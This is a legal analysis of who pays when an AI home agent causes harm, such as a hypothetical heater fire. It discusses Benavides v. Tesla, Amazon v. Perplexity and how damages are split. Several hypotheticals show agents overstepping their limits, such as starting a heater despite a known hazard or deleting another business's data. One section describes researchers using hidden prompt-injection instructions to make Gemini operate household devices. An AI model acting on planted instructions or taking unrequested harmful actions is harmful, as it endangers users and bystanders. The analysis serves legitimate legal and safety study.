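How much a user's carelessness helps a company's defense depends on how predictable the mistake was. A company has to design for the mistakes ordinary people make, so a predictable mistake can support a claim against it. Carelessness may still reduce the user's own compensation, but it is likely to defeat a claim completely only if the user did something the company had no reason to expect.

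### Mistakes a company has to expect

Under recital 31 of the Directive, the foreseeable use of a product includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Its examples are a machine's user losing concentration and groups such as children behaving as they can be expected to. So a company can't avoid liability just by showing that the user broke the instructions. A heater's manufacturer, for example, can foresee that people will dry laundry near it and that a child may well tell a voice agent to make the room very hot.

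The user's fault matters again once the court has found a defect. Under Article 13, the court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, but not because someone else's fault did. The user's carelessness can therefore reduce the user's claim for 60,000, but not the neighbour's claim for 140,000 against a company that is liable, because the neighbour did nothing wrong.

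American courts often discuss misuse in terms of superseding cause. When a company sells an unsafe product and someone else's later conduct contributes to an accident, the court can treat that conduct as the only legal cause if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen anything like it. The company then pays nothing. Ordinary carelessness seldom qualifies, and in most states the jury instead assigns each party a percentage of the fault.

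The deployer would struggle to use this defence in the heater fire, because its agent had read about the rack. The heater's maker has a better argument, because it can blame the agent as well as the user. Most makers expect people to be forgetful, but may not expect software to read about a hazard and then start the heater anyway. Even so, the most obvious risk of a heater that accepts remote starts is that it will be started at a dangerous moment, whatever the reason.

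| What the user did | Should the companies have expected it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Left a drying rack against the heater | Yes | The companies had to design for it; the user's own claim may shrink |
| Tapped "yes" without reading the agent's question | Yes, especially if the agent asks often | The same, unless the question clearly described the hazard |
| Taped over the heater's overheating cut-out | Usually not | The heater's maker may escape liability; the deployer may not, if its agent knew the heater was covered |
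| Used the agent to burn down the flat on purpose | Not as normal use | The user recovers nothing; the neighbour has a claim only if a safe agent or heater would have prevented it |

### Benavides v. Tesla

The closest case a jury has decided is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a distracted driver and a driver-assistance system shared control of a car. Judge Beth Bloom of the Southern District of Florida described the evidence before trial in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

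On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, which it limited to 45 mph on that type of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. A little over a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was killed, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

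McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and wasn't looking. He agreed that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He knew that the car wasn't self-driving and that it was his job to react to stop signs. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car if he failed to.

The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. In the heater fire, the software also had the information that should have prevented the accident.

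The victims' side argued that Autopilot's design was defective. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. They also argued that Autopilot did too little to keep him attentive. In three months he had collected 23 "strikeouts", which are forced shutdowns of Autopilot after repeated inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot. Tesla's systems recorded this, but Tesla didn't significantly restrict his use of the feature. One expert suggested disabling the steering feature for a week after three forced shutdowns.

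They also attacked the marketing, saying that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and pointing to a Tesla video claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he said Elon Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase. Bloom still considered the marketing relevant to the warnings claim. Tesla had argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. She replied that the question was whether everyone knows it is dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that Tesla's publicity made the danger less obvious to an ordinary buyer.

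The judge dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims before trial. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the warnings claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

Tesla's best argument was about causation, because the victims' experts conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone in any car and that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. The victims answered that Autopilot had made him complacent, so his inattention was partly a result of the design. They said his reliance on Autopilot would free Tesla from liability only if that reliance had been "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". Bloom let a jury decide, because under Florida law an accident can have more than one legal cause.

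On 1 August 2025 the jury found that the defect and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee, who was not a defendant. Expert Institute reports that the jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of that $129 million is $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

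*Benavides v. Tesla*, by the law firm WSHB, describes Tesla's public statements and marketing as the main issue behind the punitive award. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data, which would be a good reason for a deployer to preserve its logs.

Tesla asked for judgment in its favour, a new trial or a smaller award. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Those states' attorneys general have asked the court to reverse the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.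 The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups oppose the verdict against Tesla. They argue that the jury punished the company for leaving out three features that were not standard in 2019: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, cameras to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The braking feature might also have reacted to hazards that weren't there and caused rear-end collisions. In their view, companies will stop offering new safety features if each one creates a duty to add more.

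The argument is reasonable for the braking feature but weaker for the block on unsuitable roads. The victims had evidence that Cadillac's driver-assistance system already had such a block and that federal crash investigators had recommended one in 2017. The groups also say that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and they may be right, because a Cadillac driver can also run a stop sign. So the appeal depends heavily on whether the court accepts that Autopilot's design made McGee less attentive.

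The groups have a stronger case when they call the punitive award unusually large, but its relative size depends on which losses they compare it with. The award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the losses but only about 1.6 times the total losses.

Juries don't always blame the software. In 2023 a California jury cleared Tesla over another fatal crash, after Tesla argued that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on (Fortune, 2023). The victims in *Benavides* had a stronger case, partly because they were outside the car and had done nothing to cause the crash. The neighbour in the heater fire is in the same position.

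### When different companies make the software and the machine

Tesla made the car, wrote its software, monitored the driver and advertised the system, so the victims didn't have to find out which part had failed. Their expert Mary Cummings couldn't tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed by itself, but Tesla was responsible for both. If different companies had built Autopilot and the brake, each could have blamed the other, and her uncertainty might have left the victims unable to prove a claim against either. The neighbour in the heater fire could face the same problem if the logs were incomplete.

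Tesla had a record of all 23 strikeouts, but when an agent operates another company's device, knowledge of the misuse is also divided between the deployer and the device's maker. A deployer might know that a user dismisses every safety question, while the heater's maker sees only ordinary commands. It would be hard to blame the maker for ignoring a pattern it couldn't see, but it may see others, such as starts at full power in the middle of the working day.

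One company's advertising can also change how people use another company's product. If the deployer advertises an agent that "looks after your home", users may stop checking the heater. A court could use that statement against the deployer. It would be unfair to use it against a heater maker that had no part in the advertising, though the maker might have to allow for users not checking the heater once that habit became widespread.

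The user in the heater fire also had less control than McGee, who was in the driver's seat and could have braked. The heater's user was away from home, and the agent never asked them about the rack. A jury might therefore put much less than 67 per cent of the fault on the user. They did leave laundry against a heater, but they had asked only for a warm flat by six and may have expected to move the rack first.

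### A connection the maker never allowed

People can also connect software to a device without asking its maker. In February 2026, The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work out how his DJI Romo robot vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He wanted to steer it with a PlayStation controller. The agent helped him write the software, but Azdoufal steered the vacuum himself.

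He then found that the credentials for his own vacuum also gave him access to about 7,000 others in 24 countries, including their cameras and floor plans. DJI fixed the flaw that month.

Suppose Azdoufal had steered his own vacuum into a visitor's ankle. DJI would have a good defence because it had not consented to the connection, the vacuum followed its owner's commands, and a person was at the controls. The visitor would do better to sue Azdoufal. A claim against Anthropic would need a defect in Claude Code, and helping an owner control their own vacuum isn't obviously a defect.

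The result would be very different if somebody had used the flaw to drive a stranger's vacuum off a landing and onto a child. DJI could not defend itself by saying it had never authorized the connection, because its servers were supposed to block unauthorized connections.

The Romo case also affects what makers should expect, because coding agents have made it much easier to work out a device's private signals. This used to take considerable skill, so a maker could assume that very few customers would try. A maker should now keep basic protections, such as a vacuum's stair sensors, inside the device, where outside software can't switch them off. It doesn't have to make every home-made controller safe.

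A user may also let an agent log in to the maker's app or website as if it were the user. In the United States, the leading dispute over whether the user's permission is enough concerns online shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to do this, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it.

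Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop. She reasoned that its assistant might have the user's permission but did not have Amazon's (PYMNTS, *Amazon Injunction Could Change the Future of Agentic Commerce*).

The Ninth Circuit disagreed in August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, cancelled the order because Amazon was unlikely to win. He held that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the law concerns access by a person and the assistant was "a tool, not a person". Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that this conclusion rested partly on the system's architecture, which sent information from the screen through the user's own device. A court might decide differently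 if an agent logged in directly from its deployer's servers.

A deployer would stretch this ruling too far by citing it to argue that the user had also operated the heater. The court decided who had accessed a computer under a hacking law, not who should pay for a fire. According to Retail Insight Network, it limited the ruling to the facts before it and left liability in other settings open. The neighbour could even cite the ruling against the deployer, since a tool that a company sells to the public sounds very much like a product.

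Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of the court on 18 August, as Yona reports. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

For now, the ruling makes it harder for device makers on the American west coast to use hacking law against agents that log in with an owner's permission. A maker that objects to an agent, as Amazon did, can still show that it didn't consent to the connection, but the objection also proves that it knew about the agent. If the agent later turns on one of the maker's heaters in a dangerous way, the maker will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this.

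### Attackers who take over the agent

An outsider can sometimes control an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. In August 2025, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach demonstrated this on Google's Gemini assistant. They made it switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler in a flat, none of which the user had requested. They had told Google, which strengthened its defences before they published.

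If hidden instructions, rather than the request for a warm flat, had caused the agent to start the heater, the attacker would be liable. But the neighbour might never find out who the attacker was, and in that case would again have to seek compensation from the companies.

The Directive is fairly clear that a company can't reduce its liability for a defective product by showing that somebody else contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of an outsider who exploits a security weakness. Under the same recital, a user may receive less compensation if they negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the attack. The neighbour's claim would be unaffected because they had no control over the user's updates.

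The neighbour still has to prove that the agent was defective, and a successful attack alone doesn't prove that. Nobody knows how to make a language model ignore every hidden instruction, and the public isn't entitled to expect perfect security. But a deployer can limit the damage, for example by making its software get the user's confirmation before it operates a heater on the basis of an outsider's text. If the deployer had no such limit, the neighbour would have a strong case.

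The deployer could not rely on the defence for undiscoverable defects, even if this weakness was hard to fix, because researchers had already found it and demonstrated it on household devices.

In America, the deployer would argue that the attack was a superseding cause. Courts accept this argument more readily for deliberate crimes than for carelessness, but they generally reject it if the crime was the risk the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a landlord who leaves a front-door lock broken may still be liable for a burglary. Since the Gemini demonstration, a company that lets an agent read strangers' messages and operate heaters has had good reason to expect this kind of attack.

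The heater's maker, by contrast, could hardly have detected the attack, because the command would have looked normal on its servers. It could still be liable for omitting a time limit, since a heater that is safe only when every command is legitimate may not be safe enough.

### Actions nobody predicted

An agent may also cause harm without an attacker, in a way its maker never imagined. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that the usual rules fail in such cases.

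In their account, the law can normally base liability on either the user's control or the maker's foresight. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a contract can read the draft and is responsible for it. A company that sells an AI system for one narrow medical task can foresee the likely errors. Modern agents weaken that control and foresight because they choose their own steps, vary from one run to the next, and adapt to the user. A user who asks for a warm flat doesn't choose how the agent heats it, and a developer can't list everything the agent might do with the devices it finds.

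They warn that the law may then blame nobody, or blame the nearest human for a machine's decision. As an example of the second, they cite a California driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with Autopilot on. *Benavides* partly supports their concern, because the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver. But it also put a third on Tesla, which suggests that ordinary product law can deal with shared control.

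Their argument relies on too strict a test of foreseeability. A company normally has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Anyone could have predicted that a heater might set fire to laundry, even though nobody at the deployer could have predicted that this agent would read this camera summary and start this heater at two o'clock.

Mukherjee and Chang also object that logs record inputs and outputs but not how a system adapted internally. This gap matters if a court has to decide how much of an idea came from a person and how much from a machine, as it might in a copyright case. It matters much less in the heater fire, where the neighbour can prove what information the agent had and what command it sent.

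*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), by the same two researchers, takes a more conventional approach. It proposes that courts use an agent's observable features as evidence of the choices people made in building and running it. The agent's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. Courts could then trace responsibility to the developer, the deployer or the user without treating the agent as a legal person.

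The safety architecture is the most useful evidence of these. In the heater fire, it would show the court that the check for obstructions was missing. The agent's predictions are less useful because a negligence claim depends on what the company could foresee.

The two approaches differ in a stranger case. Suppose a user asks the agent to stop the dog barking. The agent notices that the dog goes quiet when the robot vacuum moves, so it runs the vacuum all afternoon. The dog eventually attacks the vacuum and knocks over an aquarium, and the water ruins the ceiling of the flat below.

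The deployer could not reasonably have predicted this, but it could have predicted that its agent would sometimes use household devices in odd ways. Learned Hand's formula can take account of that if the expected losses from all the odd accidents are added together:

B < P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + … + PₙLₙ

Suppose 1,000 such accidents are possible, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per command and an average loss of 50,000. The chance that any of them happens is about one in a million per command, so the expected loss is 0.05 per command. Over ten million commands, that is about ten accidents and 500,000 in damage. If a general precaution would prevent them all for less than 0.05 per command, a careful company should take it. For example, the agent could ask before using a device for a purpose the user hasn't mentioned.

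The deployer would object that any accident is foreseeable if the description is vague enough. A court that accepted "the agent might do something odd" would come close to making the company liable for every accident the agent causes. The neighbour downstairs should therefore describe the risk more narrowly, as an agent running a moving machine for hours around an unattended pet, and show that a specific limit would have prevented the flood.

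If no reasonable limit would have helped, an American negligence claim would probably fail. A claim would have a better chance in Europe, because recital 32 addresses products that develop unexpected behaviour. But the neighbour would still have to persuade the court that an agent able to send a vacuum after a dog is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

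## Dividing the damages among the parties

Suppose a court finds that the agent, its model and the heater were all defective, so the deployer, the developer and the heater's maker are liable. It also finds that the user was careless to leave a drying rack against the heater. The platform relayed the command correctly and owes nothing. The court puts 40 per cent of the fault on the deployer, 15 per cent on the developer, 20 per cent on the heater's maker and 25 per cent on the user.

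The neighbour has lost 140,000 and the user 60,000, not counting the heater itself. Dividing the total of 200,000 by fault assigns 80,000 to the deployer, 30,000 to the developer, 40,000 to the heater's maker and 50,000 to the user. If everyone can pay, European, Californian and Florida law can all lead to these figures. The laws differ in whom the victims can collect from and in who bears the shortfall when one party has no money.

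### The full amount from any company

Article 12 in the EU's consolidated text of the Directive lets victims hold companies "jointly and severally" liable for the same damage. The companies that made the agent and the heater never dealt with each other, but their products caused the same fire. The neighbour can therefore collect all 140,000 from the heater's maker, although the maker was only 20 per cent at fault. The maker can't deduct the user's 25 per cent share of the fault, because under Article 13 that share reduces only the user's own claim.

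The user can also choose which company to sue, but a 25 per cent reduction would leave the user with 45,000. The Directive doesn't prescribe this calculation, so a court could deduct more or less. The court can also count the fault of anyone for whom the user is responsible, which might include a child who hung up the laundry. But Article 15 prohibits the deployer from using its terms of service to cap what it owes either victim.

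At this stage the companies have paid 185,000 between them, and one of them may have paid nearly all of it.

### Recourse after the victims have their money

Article 14 lets a company that has paid a victim seek reimbursement from the other liable companies, but how much each owes depends on national law. Under Germany's 1989 product liability act, for example, courts had to look mainly at how far each company had caused the damage.

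Suppose the neighbour collects 140,000 from the heater's maker, and the user collects 45,000 from the deployer. If national law follows the percentages of fault, the payments work out like this:

| | Neighbour's loss | User's loss | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deployer | 56,000 | 24,000 | 80,000 |
| Developer | 21,000 | 9,000 | 30,000 |
| Heater's maker | 28,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 |
| User | 35,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 |

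The heater's maker recovers 112,000 of the 140,000 it paid, and the deployer recovers 21,000 of its 45,000. The maker has to do without the 112,000 until it is repaid. It also has to prove that the agent and its model were defective, because Article 14 applies only to companies liable under the Directive. If the developer is on another continent, the maker may decide that 21,000 isn't worth a second lawsuit.

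The user's 35,000 is less certain than the other sums. Article 14 doesn't apply to the user, because the user is not a company in the supply chain, but the Directive leaves national rules on contribution in place. If those rules require a careless user to pay for part of a neighbour's loss, the heater's maker can claim the 35,000. Otherwise, the three companies must share the full 185,000: about 98,667 for the deployer, 37,000 for the developer and 49,333 for the heater's maker.

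The Directive limits recourse against small software companies. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product has no recourse against that company if two conditions hold:

- the software company was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market, which in EU law means fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million; and
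- the manufacturer agreed in the contract to waive its right of recourse.

Partner and linked companies count towards the size limit, so a large group can't qualify through a tiny subsidiary. If the developer qualified and the deployer had paid both victims, the deployer would bear 110,000 instead of 80,000.

This gives a small developer only limited protection. The neighbour can still sue the developer for the full 140,000, because the rule concerns only recourse. It also restricts only the company that integrated the software, so a heater maker that had paid the neighbour could probably still recover 21,000 from the developer. The companies that train the leading models are far too large to benefit. The rule is more likely to help a start-up that sells something like a program for spotting obstructions in camera footage.

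### California divides only part of the loss

Before 1986, every defendant at fault in California could be liable for the victim's whole loss, as the California Supreme Court explained in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992). In 1986, voters passed Proposition 51 to protect wealthy defendants with little fault from paying for everyone else. Under the resulting statute, *Civil Code section 1431.2* (Public.Law), each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages but can still be liable for all the economic damages.

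FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* defines economic damages as objectively verifiable losses of money, such as medical expenses and the cost of repairs, and non-economic damages as losses such as pain and emotional distress. Suppose the neighbour was at home and suffered burns, so that 90,000 of the loss is economic and 50,000 is non-economic.

The neighbour can collect the 90,000 from any liable party, but each party owes only its share of the 50,000: 20,000 for the deployer, 7,500 for the developer, 10,000 for the heater's maker and 12,500 for the user. A neighbour who sues only the companies can therefore recover at most 127,500. The user's loss is all economic, so the user can collect 45,000 from any one of the companies. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability*, a model jury instruction, a claimant's negligence reduces the award even when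 the defendant is strictly liable.

An exception applies when the companies belong to the same product's chain of distribution. It comes from *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp* (1997), a California Court of Appeal case about a mountain bike whose fork broke and threw the rider. Derby had sold the fork under its own brand and wanted the jury to blame the Taiwanese manufacturer, which had welded it badly. This could have spared Derby the $300,000 in non-economic damages. The court refused because strict liability is meant to let an injured customer recover from any company in the chain without working out which one was careless.

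The California Court of Appeal's *Arena v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1998) adapted this rule to injuries from several products. If the evidence allows, a court divides the non-economic damages between the products, then treats each product's chain as a single unit. In the same court's unpublished *Wilgenbusch v. Metalclad Insulation LLC* (2023), a jury found a seller of asbestos insulation 7 per cent responsible and its two suppliers 12 per cent each. The seller had to pay for all 31 per cent, or $542,500, rather than $122,500 for its own 7 per cent.

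If a court treats the agent in the heater fire as a product, the deployer and the developer are both in its chain of distribution. Together they have 55 per cent of the fault, so the neighbour can collect 27,500 of the non-economic damages from either of them. The heater is a separate product, so its maker still owes only 10,000 of those damages.

The developer would try to avoid this by arguing that its model is a separate product. It could cite *Romine v. Johnson Controls* (2014), described in Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *Product Liability Alert*. Another car hit the claimant's from behind, her seat gave way, and she was left quadriplegic. The appeal court held that the companies that produced the seat could present evidence blaming the car's manufacturer and the makers of other parts, even though all the parts were in one car. This is hard to reconcile with the bicycle case. The neighbour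 would reply that *Romine* involved several parts that might each have been defective, whereas the complaint here is about a single decision by the agent, which the model proposed and the deployer's software allowed.

### Florida gives each company its own bill

Florida has largely abolished joint liability for accidents. Under the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), courts enter judgment against each party according to its percentage of fault, including in product liability cases. The neighbour can collect 56,000 from the deployer, 21,000 from the developer, 28,000 from the heater's maker and 35,000 from the user, and must pursue all four to recover the full 140,000.

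A defendant in Florida can also blame someone the claimant hasn't sued, but it must identify that person if it can and prove their fault at trial. Tesla benefited from this in *Benavides*, where the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to a driver who wasn't a defendant. If the neighbour sues only the heater's maker, the maker will blame the other three and pay 28,000.

The table shows the most the neighbour could collect from each company.

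| Company | Directive | California, negligence | California, strict liability | Florida |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deployer | 140,000 | 110,000 | 117,500 | 56,000 |
| Developer | 140,000 | 97,500 | 117,500 | 21,000 |
| Heater's maker | 140,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 28,000 |

The user can collect 24,000, 9,000 and 12,000 from the three companies, or 45,000 in all. Since 2023, anyone in Florida who is more than 50 per cent at fault for their own harm recovers nothing, except in medical negligence cases. If the user were exactly 50 per cent at fault, they would still get 30,000.

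Suppose the jury learns that the user had scorched a shirt on the same heater a week earlier, and raises the user's share to 55 per cent. The deployer's share falls to 24 per cent, the developer's to 9 and the heater maker's to 12. The user now recovers nothing, though in California a user who was 55 per cent at fault could still recover 27,000. The neighbour can still sue everyone, but must collect 77,000 from the user and can collect only 63,000 from the companies. The companies' combined liability falls from 150,000 to 63,000, which gives them a strong incentive to emphasise the user's fault at trial.

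A few states, including Maryland, still follow the old rule of contributory negligence, under which a claimant who was even slightly at fault can't recover anything for negligence.

### When the deployer has no money

The deployer is probably the company most likely to become insolvent. It may be a start-up with few assets besides its software, and a fault in that software could cause many fires at once. Suppose it does become insolvent and pays none of its 80,000 share.

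In Europe, the victims can still collect 140,000 and 45,000 from either of the other two companies. National law determines how those two share the deployer's 80,000. If they split it in proportion to their fault, 15 to 20, the developer pays about 34,286 more and the heater's maker about 45,714 more. National law might also require the user to cover part of what the deployer owed for the neighbour's loss.

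California law gives more guidance. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two appeal court decisions from 1983. In one, two solvent parties who were 10 and 40 per cent at fault had to cover an insolvent party's share in proportion to their fault, so they bore 20 and 80 per cent of the damages. In the other, the court made a claimant, a driver who was 20 per cent at fault, bear twice as much of the shortfall as a defendant who was 10 per cent at fault.

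If a court applied this to both claims in the heater fire, the developer would pay an extra 15,000, the heater's maker 20,000 and the user 25,000 to cover the deployer's 60,000 share of the economic losses. The deployer also owed the neighbour 20,000 in non-economic damages. The developer has to pay that amount if the agent is a product and the developer belongs to its chain. Otherwise, the neighbour loses it.

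In Florida, nobody takes over the deployer's share. The neighbour loses 56,000 and the user loses 24,000.

| Who finally bears the 200,000 | Everyone can pay | Directive | California, negligence | California, strict liability | Florida |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deployer | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer | 30,000 | 64,286 | 45,000 | 65,000 | 30,000 |
| Heater's maker | 40,000 | 85,714 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
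| User | 50,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 | 74,000 |
| Neighbour | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 56,000 |

*In every column after the first, the deployer is insolvent.*

The heater's maker has reason to complain about the European result, because it bears 43 per cent of the loss though it was only 20 per cent at fault and never chose the deployer. But Florida's rule makes the neighbour, who was not at fault, bear 28 per cent. Other states' rules fall between these two. Connecticut, Illinois and Oregon divide an uncollectable share among the remaining parties in proportion to fault, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In Texas, a defendant more than half at fault can be liable for the entire sum.

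If the user has no money either, the neighbour isn't affected under the Directive, because the companies have to pay in full. In California the neighbour would lose another 12,500, and in Florida another 35,000.

### Arguing over the percentages

In the heater fire, each percentage point of fault is worth $2,000. A California jury sets the percentages without a formula. It gets a list of everyone who contributed to the harm and assigns each a percentage of the fault, and the percentages must total 100. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* (2017) tells jurors to decide the total damages without considering anyone's percentage.

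Juries can divide responsibility between companies that are liable under different kinds of rules. In 1978 the California Supreme Court allowed a claimant's carelessness to be weighed against a manufacturer's strict liability, though it admitted that this was like comparing "apples and oranges". In another case that year, a shopping cart injured a customer, and the jury put 20 per cent of the responsibility on the manufacturer, for a defect, and 80 per cent on the supermarket, which had also failed to maintain the cart.

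Lawyers usually argue about causation, blame and the ability to prevent the harm. Causation seldom yields a percentage, even though it sounds like the most objective of the three. Both the agent's command and the drying rack were necessary for the fire, so it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

Test runs don't settle how a court should divide the agent's 55 per cent share of the damages between the developer and the deployer. In the runs imagined earlier, the agent started the blocked heater 60 times in 100, but only 5 times when the deployer told it to check for obstructions. The developer would say that the missing instruction explains 55 of the 60 dangerous starts, or 92 per cent. Suppose another company's model, without any such instruction, starts the heater 3 times in 100. The deployer would then say that the developer's model explains 57 of the 60, or 95 per cent. Both calculations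 are correct, because either company could have prevented nearly all of the dangerous starts by itself.

So the parties are left to divide the damages by who was at fault and who could have prevented the harm. The deployer bears the largest share here because its software had received the warning about the rack and had time to ask the user. The heater's maker could have limited remote starts, but it knew nothing about this rack.

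An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that a lawyer can probably predict that the deployer will get more of the fault than the developer, but not whether it will get 40 per cent or 60. Participants judged whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it, and then divided the fault. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally but more of the other factors counted against one of them, that party got at least as much of the fault as the other 84 per cent of the time. When participants gave the same answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37 per cent of the time.

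Legislators could tell courts to compare the two companies' fault directly. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 does this for developers and deployers of automated decision systems, but it covers discrimination claims rather than fires.

### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

A jury can't list the agent among the parties at fault, but jurors may still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues asked who receives that blame when the law doesn't allow jurors to assign it to the software.

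They recruited 199 American adults with university degrees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person judged two of four invented cases, and every case involved a loss of $100,000:

- A scammer used cloned recordings of an influencer's voice to fake her kidnapping.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast.
- An editor uploaded an unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for other users.
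- A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to speed up a slow website, and it deleted another business's data from the server they shared.

The case of the deleted data is the most similar to the heater fire, because the agent took a harmful step that nobody had requested and didn't ask first.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company behind the AI and the AI system itself. Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants faulted the AI much more often when the company's system had contributed to the harm. They gave it a share in 37 per cent of the answers about the deleted data, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those about the diet.

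The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent, at least some of its share went to the user, the victim or both. The user's share rose in 31 of these, the victim's in 23, and both in 17. The company that built and ran the AI might be expected to take the AI's whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee's mistakes.

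That figure assumes that the company should take the AI's whole share. For example, three participants had each put 10 per cent of the fault on the victim, 40 on the company, 35 on the user and 15 on the AI. One moved all 15 of the AI's points to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion, to 12, 47 and 41. The third raised the victim's share to 25 and the user's to 45, and cut the company's to 30. Scaling up is natural and doesn't show that a participant wanted to spare the company. Counting only larger shifts towards the victim or user lowers the figure to 26 of 95 answers, or 27 per cent.

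Even scaling up in proportion can cost a user money. Suppose a juror in the heater case first assigns 32 per cent to the deployer, 12 to the developer, 16 to the heater's maker, 20 to the user and 20 to the agent. Removing the agent and scaling up the other shares produces the 40, 15, 20 and 25 per cent used above. If the deployer took the agent's whole share instead, it would have 52 per cent and the user would stay at 20. The user would end up paying 40,000 instead of 50,000, and the deployer 104,000 instead of 80,000. In Florida, the neighbour could collect 72,800 from the deployer instead of 56,000.

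In the last phase, the researchers taught some participants a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies compensation to a victim who bears half or more of the fault, and showed them what each party would pay. Only 10 of their 258 answers changed enough to cross the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from people who had learned only rules without thresholds. None of the participants who crossed it mentioned the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, which restored the right to compensation, and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10 to 51 per cent and justified this by assuming a promise that wasn't in the case description.

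The study is good evidence that some people will blame an AI system if a form gives them that option, but weaker evidence of how real juries would decide. The participants read a paragraph and answered alone, whereas jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for days and then have to agree with each other. All the participants also went through the phase in which they could blame the AI, an option real juries never have. Without a comparison group that skipped that phase, nobody can tell whether real jurors would reach the same percentages.

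The results also apply poorly to the neighbour's case. In all four scenarios the victim had helped cause the loss, so participants could plausibly assign the victim more of the fault. The neighbour did nothing to cause the loss, so jurors who blamed the agent less would presumably blame the user or one of the companies more. None of the scenarios included a separate device maker or model developer, so the study can't show whether jurors would shift the agent's share to the heater's maker.

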